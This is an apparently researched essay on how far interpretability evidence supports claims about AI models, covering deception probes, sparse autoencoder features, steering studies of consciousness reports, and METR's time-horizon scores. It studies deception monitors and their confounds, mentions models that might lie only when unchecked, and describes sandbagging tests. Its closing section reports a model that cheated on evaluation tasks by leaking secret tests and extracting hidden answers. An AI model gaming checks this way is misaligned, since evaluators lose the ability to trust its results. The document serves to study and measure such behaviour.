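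### An effect of model size that came from the fitting

Choices made in fitting a probe can also produce an apparent trend across models. Kumar told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to reply in eight different styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, and applied deception probes trained only on plain replies. The average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. From 4 billion parameters upwards, deception seemed to get harder to detect as models grew.

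Kumar suspected that larger models follow style instructions more closely and so lose the surface features the probes had learned. To test this, Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the probes' training data for the 4-billion and 27-billion models, then tested the new probes on the other four styles. The average AUROCs were 0.979 and 0.983, respectively. Kumar concludes that the effect of size came entirely from narrow training data.

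The apparent effect of model size did come from how Kumar fitted the probes, but the change of layer probably contributed more than the added styles. For this experiment, Kumar moved the 27-billion model's probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain replies averaged about 0.92 over the eight styles, compared with about 0.91 for the corresponding probe on the 4-billion model. The difference between the two sizes had therefore disappeared before Kumar added other styles to the training data. Adding them raised the average on unfamiliar styles by about 0.06 for both models. Both the plain and the styled training data used prompts to produce the deception, so the improved probes may also be better at detecting the instruction.

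### What separating the labels can settle

Each design tests whether a probe follows its intended label or one particular competitor. In each case, other labels still go together:

| Design | Labels that it separates | Labels that still go together |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on negated sentences | Being true and being true without a "not" | Being true and being widely believed |
| Checking whether instructed lies succeeded | The instruction to lie and a false answer | The instruction and an intention to deceive |
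| Training on ally and rival trials | The true bit and the prescribed answer | The true bit and the bit stated in the prompt |
| Placing both replies after the persona's prompt | The persona prompt and a false reply | Default belief and fact |
| Testing on unfamiliar styles | A familiar style and deception | The instruction and deception |

The study by von Klinski and colleagues can't show whether their new probe tracks facts or the model's default beliefs. They discarded every question that the default assistant got wrong, so "true" and "agrees with the default belief" were the same label for the remaining questions. The new probe's training labels also recorded facts. A probe for facts and a probe for the model's beliefs would therefore get the same results throughout the study. To tell them apart, researchers would need questions that the assistant consistently answers wrongly. A probe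 for beliefs should flag the correct answer to such a question as a lie, but a probe for facts shouldn't.

A test on cases where the labels disagree can show that a probe doesn't track the property it is named after. If the probe passes, that rules out only the competing properties included in the test. The test also needs enough disagreements. If the labels agree at a rate of p, researchers need on average 25/(1 − p) trials to collect 25 disagreements, which is 100 trials when p is 75%, 500 when it is 95% and 2,500 when it is 99%. Jayabahu uses this calculation to check whether a study is worth running. When p is 100%, no number of trials is enough, and researchers have to design new trials where the labels disagree.

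Designing rival trials may require labelled examples of the behaviour the probe is meant to catch. Jayabahu's mixed probe needed rival trials with known answers, but a developer may have no confirmed lies from a model that nobody has caught deceiving. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a commentary, similarly argues that developers need a detailed understanding of the model to check whether a deception probe works, even though such probes seem to let them do without it.

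Developers don't always need to know exactly which property a probe tracks. If two properties occur together in training and in every setting where the probe will run, the distinction makes no practical difference. For a monitor that flags false answers to customers' factual questions, "false" and "contradicts the default belief" may be close enough, as long as the model knows the subject well. The two differ when the model is mistaken, and a developer can estimate how often that happens by checking a sample of answers. A sample of past replies is less reassuring when the model may be trying to deceive its developers, because it might behave differently when it has more to gain.

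## When an internal direction or feature represents what its label says

Jayabahu's mixed probe recovered the secret bit perfectly, but that left open whether the model used it. Someone who says that a model represents deception at layer 20, or that its "deception" feature switched on, may be making any of these claims:

- Decodability: an observer can predict from the activations whether a reply is deceptive.
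- Use: the model's later computation depends on that information.
- Representation: the activations stand for deception, and can therefore get it wrong, as a map can put a river in the wrong place.

Suppose two numbers in an activation, x₁ and x₂, are both 1 when a reply is deceptive and 0 when it is honest, but the later layers use only x₁. A probe on either number can identify deceptive replies perfectly. Setting x₂ to zero leaves every reply unchanged, while setting x₁ to zero may change some. We still can't tell from these results whether x₁ represents deception or something that accompanies it, such as an instruction to deceive.

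### Control tasks

High accuracy isn't enough to show even that a property is decodable, because a probe can memorise its answers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 12. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them correctly only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

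Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both label parts of speech with 95% accuracy, but one scores 60% on the control task and the other 92%. Their selectivities are 35 and 3 points. The second probe could have got most of its 95% by memorising which words are usually nouns, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the time were not selective when applied to the language model ELMo.

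The same check would work for deception. A researcher with replies from 50 scenarios could give each scenario a random label, train the probe on some replies from every scenario, and test it on the rest. A high score would mean that the probe can learn a separate label for each scenario, and so could have done the same with the real labels. The test has to use new replies because, with 1,000 training replies and activations of 5,000 numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on the training set.

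A control task, which trains a probe on random labels, can catch memorising but not confounding. For example, a probe that detects the instruction to deceive, rather than deception itself, would still pass the test because it would do badly on random labels.

### Criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have argued for decades about when an internal state represents something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions that many of them accept and put them in a form that researchers can test on language models. Let D be a task, meaning a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For each input s, the system S computes an activation h(s), and h(D) is the set of all these activations. The pattern h(D) represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

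- Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
- Use: S uses this information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding uses an invented example to show what the last criterion adds. BERT, an early language model from Google, is used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the failure only if some activation represented the word's part of speech incorrectly. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if the rest of the system, using it in the usual way, treats the input as having a label that it doesn't have.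 The researcher could test the suggestion by editing the activation to encode "noun", leaving everything else about it unchanged, and checking whether BERT now accepts the sentence.

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active while the model writes a story about a con man. This is a false alarm if the feature represents deception by the model, but if it represents deception as a topic, the feature is correct and the label is wrong. The activations are the same in both cases, so the standard of correctness has to come from something else. According to *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on how several sciences use the word "representation", it can come from an assumption about the task. A brain area that responds to face-like objects makes a mistake if faces are what matter to the animal, but not if it merely carries information about face-like shapes. The standard can also come from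 an assumption about which format is usable. If only information that a linear readout can extract counts, then the errors of the best possible linear readout may count as misrepresentations.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions for information and use close to Harding's, but omits the misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it on the grounds that representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone. This seems right as far as it goes, since a model can represent a fact correctly and still fail because it lacks skill. The paper also objects to tying representation to a task, which would be awkward in a general theory. But anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm has already chosen a task and needs a way to identify false alarms.

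### Criteria for belief

Lying and strategic deception involve the speaker's beliefs, so a deception label often depends on a second representation, of what the model takes to be true. After finding truth probes that had learned to detect the word "not", Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, asked what an internal state would have to be like to count as belief. They proposed four requirements:

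- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent. If it marks "The earth orbits the sun" as true, it should mark a paraphrase as true and the negation as false.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, for chemistry as well as for geography.
- Use: it helps to determine what the model writes.

A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful calling it a belief becomes. If accuracy were the only requirement, any probe that tracks what people commonly believe would qualify. The standard also shouldn't demand perfect accuracy, because a system that could never be wrong would not have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that qualifies, and they think talking about a model's beliefs wouldn't be very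 useful in that case.

Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. An economist can let a person choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer which one the person finds more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care. But researchers can read and edit every number inside the model and restart it repeatedly from the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

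### Matching the evidence to the claim

Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence for such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Let h be the activation at some layer and y the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request.

The lowest rung concerns associations. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), the activation h helps predict whether the model refuses, y. The next rung concerns interventions. Pearl writes do(h := h̃) for setting the activation to a chosen value h̃ while the rest of the computation runs as usual. If p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, at least on the prompts tested. The top rung concerns counterfactuals about single cases, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt in which a user tricked it into helping.

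Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't support a claim on a higher one. An activation can predict refusal without influencing it if an earlier layer influences both. Steering shows that a direction can be used to control refusal, but the model may not normally rely on it, and other directions may work as well. An average over many prompts doesn't show what would have happened on a particular one. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims mostly unverifiable without controlled data. That may be a little pessimistic for single replies, because a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one activation changed. She still has to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the words the model had already written.

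Applied to a direction labelled "deception", the scheme gives something like this:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is decodable | Correct predictions on new replies, a low score on a control task, and test cases that separate deception from its confounders | Whether the model uses the information |
| Changing the direction changes how often the model deceives | Steering, compared with steering along other directions by the same amount | Whether the model uses this direction when nobody steers it |
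| The model deceived in this reply because of the direction | A rerun of the same case with only the direction changed | Whether other cases work the same way |
| The direction represents deception | Evidence of use, plus a standard for when the activation is wrong | Whether another standard would fit as well |

The standard in the last row is outside the ladder, because no intervention can show whether a feature that fires on crime fiction is firing in error.

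Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting more than the method supports. They rated how strong each claim was by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and concede that some authors use these verbs out of habit. The figure is therefore better evidence of how an outside reader would interpret the papers than of what their authors believed.

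### Steering "deception" and asking about consciousness

One experiment is a hard test of these criteria because nobody can check the model's answers against the facts. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) studied when models claim to be conscious. Their prompt told the model to focus on focus itself and to keep feeding its output back into its input, without mentioning consciousness. Six of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported some experience in 66–100% of trials, compared with at most 2% of trials with comparison prompts. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial, both after the focusing prompt and with no preparation.

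Berg and colleagues tested whether the models were role-playing by using a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the focusing prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they steered two to four of the features at once, either down (to values from −0.6 to −0.4) or up (to values from 0.4 to 0.6), with 50 trials in each direction.

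The model said yes in 48 of 50 trials (96%) with the features suppressed and in 8 of 50 (16%) with them amplified, far too large a gap for chance. Berg and colleagues then steered the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with suppression and 20% with amplification, and the truthful share was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. They suggest that the features may lie on a general "honesty axis", and that the model may be role-playing when it denies experience.

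The steering clearly did something. What it says about the model depends on what the features track:

| If the features track | Then suppressing them | And the 96% means that |
|---|---|---|
| Lying by the model | Stops it from lying | The model represents itself as conscious and otherwise hides it |
| Role-play | Makes it drop a character | The denials belong to the assistant character |
| A trained habit of denying consciousness | Removes the habit | The model says yes when nothing stops it, perhaps in imitation of human writing |
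| Deception as a topic | Steers the text away from talk of pretence | Words about fakery had been favouring a denial |
| Nothing in particular | Disturbs the computation | The answer is easy to push around |

Only under the first reading does the experiment reveal a belief, and even then the belief could be false.

Berg and colleagues argue against the idea that the yes answers come from role-play. If the model said yes to play a part, amplifying role-play should have produced more yes answers, but it produced fewer. This is a fair point against one simple version of the idea. They also mention that the model might produce such language by continuing patterns in human self-description, without representing this as role-play. Suppressing a role-play feature wouldn't stop that.

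Berg and colleagues have a harder time showing that the denials were role-play or lies. After three comparison prompts (one about Roman history, one about consciousness as a topic, and one with no preparation), the model reported no experience in any trial, whether they suppressed or amplified the features. If these features produced the model's standard denials, suppressing them should have removed some of those denials too. Berg and colleagues could answer that the denials are true in those conditions, because only the focusing prompt brings about the state that the model reports. That answer is consistent, but it means the features don't explain the disclaimers that models give without that prompt.

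The third reading is that developers train models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features just relaxes that training. To test this, Berg and colleagues steered the same features on prompts about violence, hate, sex, politics and self-harm, and had another model score the replies from 1 to 5. With suppression, the averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.35, so the model hadn't lost its restraint in general, though it might still have lost a narrower habit, such as denying that it is conscious. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists removing a model's "refusal direction" as one way to make it report more on its own internal states, and warns that this could make self-reports more convincing without making them faithful. Berg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out partial unlearning, and that a proper test would need models from before this training.

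The wording of the replies is slight evidence for the fourth reading. With the features amplified, one reply called the model "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". Others mentioned simulating, fabricating and keeping up appearances. Amplifying a feature that promotes talk of pretence would produce replies like these whatever the model took to be true.

The TruthfulQA results don't distinguish between the readings. A model that adopts a character, or drifts towards the subject of trickery, will probably also give more false answers. The results also compare two steered conditions, so they don't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than it is without steering or amplification made it less truthful.

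The most useful missing comparison is with random features. If steering two to four unrelated features by the same amounts also moved the answers from 16% to 96%, the labels would not explain the change. Other work suggests that this is a real possibility. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a study of features related to what a model knows, found that switching off its 200 best features had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it cites earlier work with larger sets in which random features had as large an effect. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* steered features in the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, to bring back abilities the model had been told to hide. The results were mixed, and relevant features such as deception did only slightly better than unrelated ones.

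By Harding's criteria, the experiment establishes little about the labels. The features carry some information about deception, or they wouldn't have got those labels, but nobody tested whether they distinguish this model's lies from its honest statements. Steering shows that the features can influence the model's output, but not that the model ordinarily uses them. In the usual kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature can't go below zero, so a setting of −0.6 puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. It would help to know whether the features were active after the focusing prompt, before any steering. If they weren't, the model can't have been using them to lie.

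### A check with truth probes

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the steering. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) ran the closest check in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They asked open models 51 yes-no questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and about language models in general. They then used truth probes to check whether the models represented their own answers as true.

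To keep the probes from just predicting the model's answer, Kaiser and Enderby trained them partly on forced answers, much as von Klinski and colleagues did. They also included questions that they assumed a model had been trained to answer falsely. For example, a model denies knowing how people assemble firearms, although it very likely does know. The best probe, an ordinary logistic regression, passed a test on new questions of this kind about fraud and hacking. When Qwen3-32B denied having the knowledge, the probe gave a probability close to 1 that the true answer was yes.

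On consciousness, the probe's results agreed with the model's answers. Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself, and the probe gave 0.98 and 0.07. If the model had been trained to deny being conscious but disbelieved the denial, the probe should have contradicted that denial, as it did the ones about fraud and hacking.

Kaiser and Enderby also tried a focusing prompt like Berg's. With Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model that Berg and colleagues steered, the prompt raised the probability that the model would say it is conscious from 0.22 to 0.45, while the probe's probability hardly changed, from 0.20 to 0.22. When the question was whether humans are conscious, the model's probability of a yes fell from 0.96 to 0.62, and the probe's fell from 0.98 to 0.54. The prompt presumably didn't make the model doubt human consciousness. It seems to have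 disturbed both the answers and the probe, so the probe's steadiness on the model's own consciousness is weaker evidence that the prompt changed the model's answers without changing its beliefs.

Kaiser and Enderby conclude that their probe satisfies Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use requirements, partly satisfies coherence, and has some support for uniformity. Their evidence that the model uses what the probe reads is weak. They cite the probe's accuracy, its stability when the model has to give a fixed answer, and its success with knowledge the model denies having. All of this is correlational, since they didn't change the state the probe reads to see whether the model's answers changed too. Uniformity is also hard to establish, because they trained the probe on questions about bruises and firearms, and nobody has a set of correct answers about machine consciousness to test it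 on.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering may make the model believe it is conscious, rather than stop it from hiding that belief. Running a truth probe during the steering would test this. If the probe classified "I am conscious" as true before anyone suppressed the features, the model was concealing a belief. If the classification changed to true only with suppression, the steering created the belief. If it stayed false while the model claimed to be conscious, suppressing "deception" made the model say something it didn't believe. On present evidence, the last case is just as possible as the first.

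### When the label fails

It is much easier to judge whether a text contains reasoning than whether a model is conscious. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that an ordinary procedure would label "reasoning". They ran six open models on worked solutions and on general web text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, as measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation).

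Worked solutions contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore", as well as reasoning. So Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became more active.

Those percentages include weak effects, because Ma and colleagues counted any significant rise with a d of at least 0.2. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, which is hardly enough to say a feature has switched on. In the 14 combinations with their main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8. This is still a serious problem for the label, because adding three stray tokens to a web page doesn't make it an argument.

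Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate hypotheses about what each feature detected and write texts to prove the "reasoning" label wrong. Some texts contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature to more than half its highest level. Others paraphrased real reasoning and were meant to keep activation below 5% of that level. After up to ten rounds per feature, the label had failed this test for all 248. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to a formal academic tone.

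The result of none out of 248 is less conclusive than it sounds because the test is very strict. A determined search for counterexamples would probably also reject some features whose labels are right for most purposes. Only testing features whose meanings are independently known could show how many. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this procedure. Reasoning may be spread over many features, or some features may respond to a mixture of reasoning and its usual wording.

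Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might capture the wording of reasoning more readily than its content. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue of size 1 in a single direction, the trace of a word like "wait". The other also has a typical total size of 1, but it varies with the content and spreads over 100 directions, so each gets about 0.1. With a penalty of λΣ|zᵢ| and directions at right angles, the best code subtracts λ/2 from the size of every entry and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, but an entry of typical size 0.1 survives only when it exceeds 0.2, about one time in twenty if the entries follow a bell curve. The code therefore keeps the trace of "wait" and loses almost everything specific to the reasoning. The calculation leaves out most of how real autoencoders learn,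 as Ma and colleagues say, but it gives a reason to expect the same problem with deception, which is at least as varied as reasoning and has its own stock phrases.

Labels for simpler things can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reproduced basic results on features and steering with a small Llama model but still urges major caution, in part because of failures like the one in its title. A dictionary of sparse features doesn't necessarily make deception easier to detect, either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained detectors on raw activations and on sparse features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B, and the sparse features brought no clear improvement.

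### Different dictionaries, many directions

Even a feature that deserves its label might not appear in a different training run. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them.

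The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that a single feature can be a mixture. They broke down a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

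The training objective can favour one set of concepts over another. Suppose every text shows someone deceiving either a user or a rival, and the activation is the sum of a "deception" arrow and a "user" or "rival" arrow, where all three arrows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with a row for each arrow represents a text about a deceived user with two active features of strength 1, so Σ|zᵢ| is 2. A dictionary with one row for "deceiving a user" and one for "deceiving a rival", also of length 1, represents the same text with one active feature of strength √2, so Σ|zᵢ| is about 1.41. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. A researcher who searched the second dictionary for a general deception feature would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have the concept.

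A low loss therefore shows only that a dictionary is one good way to describe the activations, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Here, texts about users who are not being deceived would help distinguish the concepts.

The direction a linear probe finds isn't always the only one that works. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo and colleagues trained probes to tell a model's deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. After finding one direction w, of length 1, they removed it from every activation x by replacing x with x − (x·w)w. A newly trained probe could still tell the arguments apart using another direction. They repeated this until new probes no longer worked, which took about 20 rounds in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models.

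These directions are at right angles to one another, and each classifies deception to some extent, so "the deception direction" misleadingly implies that there is only one. Some of the directions may reflect topics or phrases that happened to go with the wrong answers in this dataset, and would then stop working elsewhere. Or the model's distinction may take up many dimensions, with each direction capturing part of it, as Joshi and colleagues suggest for concepts in general. The difference matters for monitoring only once the texts change, but it matters for steering immediately, because a researcher who removes one direction may leave the model with dozens of others that it can use. If the model's deception continues, that doesn't show that the removed direction played no part.

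### Deception in the whole and in the parts

"The model deceived the user" attributes beliefs and aims to a whole system, while "Direction w has a value of 3 at layer 20" describes one part of a system and attributes neither. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of statement are related.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. A computational explanation describes which outputs the system gives for which inputs, and why this suits its task. An algorithmic explanation describes the steps and internal representations the system uses to produce those outputs. An implementational explanation describes the physical parts or, for a language model, the operations on lists of numbers. Claims about representation belong to the algorithmic level. Harding allows that nothing might be true of language models at that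 level. In that case, every claim about what they represent would be false, even if we described their behaviour and arithmetic correctly.

On one view, intentional words such as "believes" and "deceives" don't depend on the middle level. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. People predicted one another this way for thousands of years without examining each other's brains. Herrmann and Levinstein note that decision theory also derives a person's beliefs and desires from preferences alone. If this is right, the labels on internal directions depend on prior judgements about behaviour. A direction is labelled "deception" because it occurs with conduct that people already recognise as deceptive. If the two permanently stopped occurring together, researchers would change the label on the direction, not their verdict on the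 conduct. On this view, a model could also deceive without any deception feature, since the word describes its overall pattern of behaviour.

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose two models each tell a user that a software test passed when it failed. One model read the log and contradicted it, while the other guessed without opening the log. Only the first model lied, and examining what each had computed from the log could tell them apart. Herrmann and Levinstein give the practical example of a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. The model could base a recommendation on race or gender but cite experience, and a single explanation would not reveal this.

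Testers could also tell these models apart by their behaviour in other circumstances. They could change the log, or swap the applicant's gender and keep the experience the same. That is often the better experiment, and it needs no labelled features, but it works only for circumstances that testers can create. A model might lie only when it judges that nobody can check its answer, and testers can't easily create that situation and still check the answer. Here they can use evidence from inside the model to distinguish cases that look the same in every test anyone has run.

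Ned Block extended the reply with an imaginary machine that holds a normal conversation by looking up each response in an enormous table prepared in advance. It would behave like a thinking person in every possible conversation, yet Block denied that it thinks. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that internal organisation is part of what makes a system a thinker, not just a clue to how it would behave. Dennett's followers can reject Block's judgement, and no experiment on language models will settle the disagreement.

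This disagreement matters less for interpretability than one might expect, because both sides have to start from the model's behaviour. Before a researcher can use a direction to tell a lie from a guess, she needs cases where she already knows the answer, such as ones involving a log she wrote herself.

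## What a capability score takes for granted

Evaluators also start from a model's behaviour, but unlike interpretability researchers they usually study only that, so they have no direction or feature to interpret. But their best-known result is given in hours, and converting passes and failures into hours requires assumptions about people, tasks and the shape of a curve.

### From passes and failures to hours

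The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 its test suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the range is so wide because no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined several sets of tasks and put them on one scale according to how long they take humans.

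The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two times, the square root of their product). If there is no successful time, a researcher estimates t.
2. The model attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. A program fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to the results. Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the sigmoid function that linear probes also use. The program picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.
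4. To get a margin of error, the program redraws families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again each time.

On a task of length h, the difference in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with a slope added and the AI model's ability set to log h. The Rasch model estimates each question's difficulty from the answers, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty to log t, the logarithm of the time humans take.

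The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Since p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), solving for t gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

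The formula gives a time horizon of about one minute at a 98% success rate and about 121 hours at 20%. Neither figure is very reliable. METR had no task longer than 30 hours, so the 121-hour figure is an extrapolation. For high success rates, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, said in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

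### Twelve hours, nine hours or seven

METR's official 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is so wide because METR places a model's horizon between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few it couldn't do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

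In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how far the figure moves with other defensible choices:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, before a correction in March 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
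| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The correction in the first two rows removed a penalty on large values of β (a form of regularisation) that METR had mistakenly left in the fitting program. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

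The third row counts every task under 15 minutes as passed. That would be a better performance than Opus 4.6 gave, yet it shortens the 50% horizon by a quarter, because the fitting program penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks, and the model passes nine attempts out of ten. The one failure adds −log 0.001, or 6.9, to the loss. If a flatter curve predicts 90% on these tasks, all ten attempts together add only 3.3. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve, and a flatter curve that still fits the medium tasks takes longer to fall to 50%. For example, if two curves both give 80% on one-hour tasks, the one with a slope of 0.8 reaches 50% at 5.7 hours and the one with a slope of 0.6 at 10.1 hours. Counting the short tasks as passed has the opposite effect on the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, which nearly doubles, to over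 two hours.

METR tried about ten other curves and methods, some of which allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, and METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes on that curve. Several others, including the standard curve, came next, with about equal accuracy. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt the 12-hour estimate, but not a very strong reason to prefer the shorter one.

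The private tasks matter because a model may have been trained on public ones. METR had published 34 of the tasks, including all five in a set of long AI research problems called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 did far better on these five than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, rising from 0% to 100% on one and from 25% to 100% on another. But Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The 7 hours 11 minutes is the horizon on a different mix of tasks, one without RE-Bench, and is probably not the 12-hour figure corrected for contamination. Dropping a handful of long tasks accounts for most of the nearly five-hour difference.

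Errors in the human times push the horizon up. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because of these errors, so they are likely to be shorter than METR thinks. Models whose horizons are near the length of the suite's longest tasks then get credit for passing 20-hour tasks that might really take 10.

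Because the noise in the human times can't be removed, METR estimated its effect by adding as much noise again. This multiplied the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 1.57 on average, so METR divided the 12-hour estimate by 1.57 to get a noise-free estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, since the same amount of added noise made no difference in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others. A simpler check, capping every task length at 8 hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%.

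METR notes that all these results stay inside the confidence interval, and it considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. That seems right, but the interval covers only part of the uncertainty about tasks. The program computes the interval by resampling the tasks METR has, so it reflects how the result might change with fewer or more RE-Bench problems, but not how it might change with kinds of work that aren't in the suite.

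### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, step 2 of the calculation turned out to matter more than all the curve-fitting, even though METR's tasks have automatic graders and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

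The 50% horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave it out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

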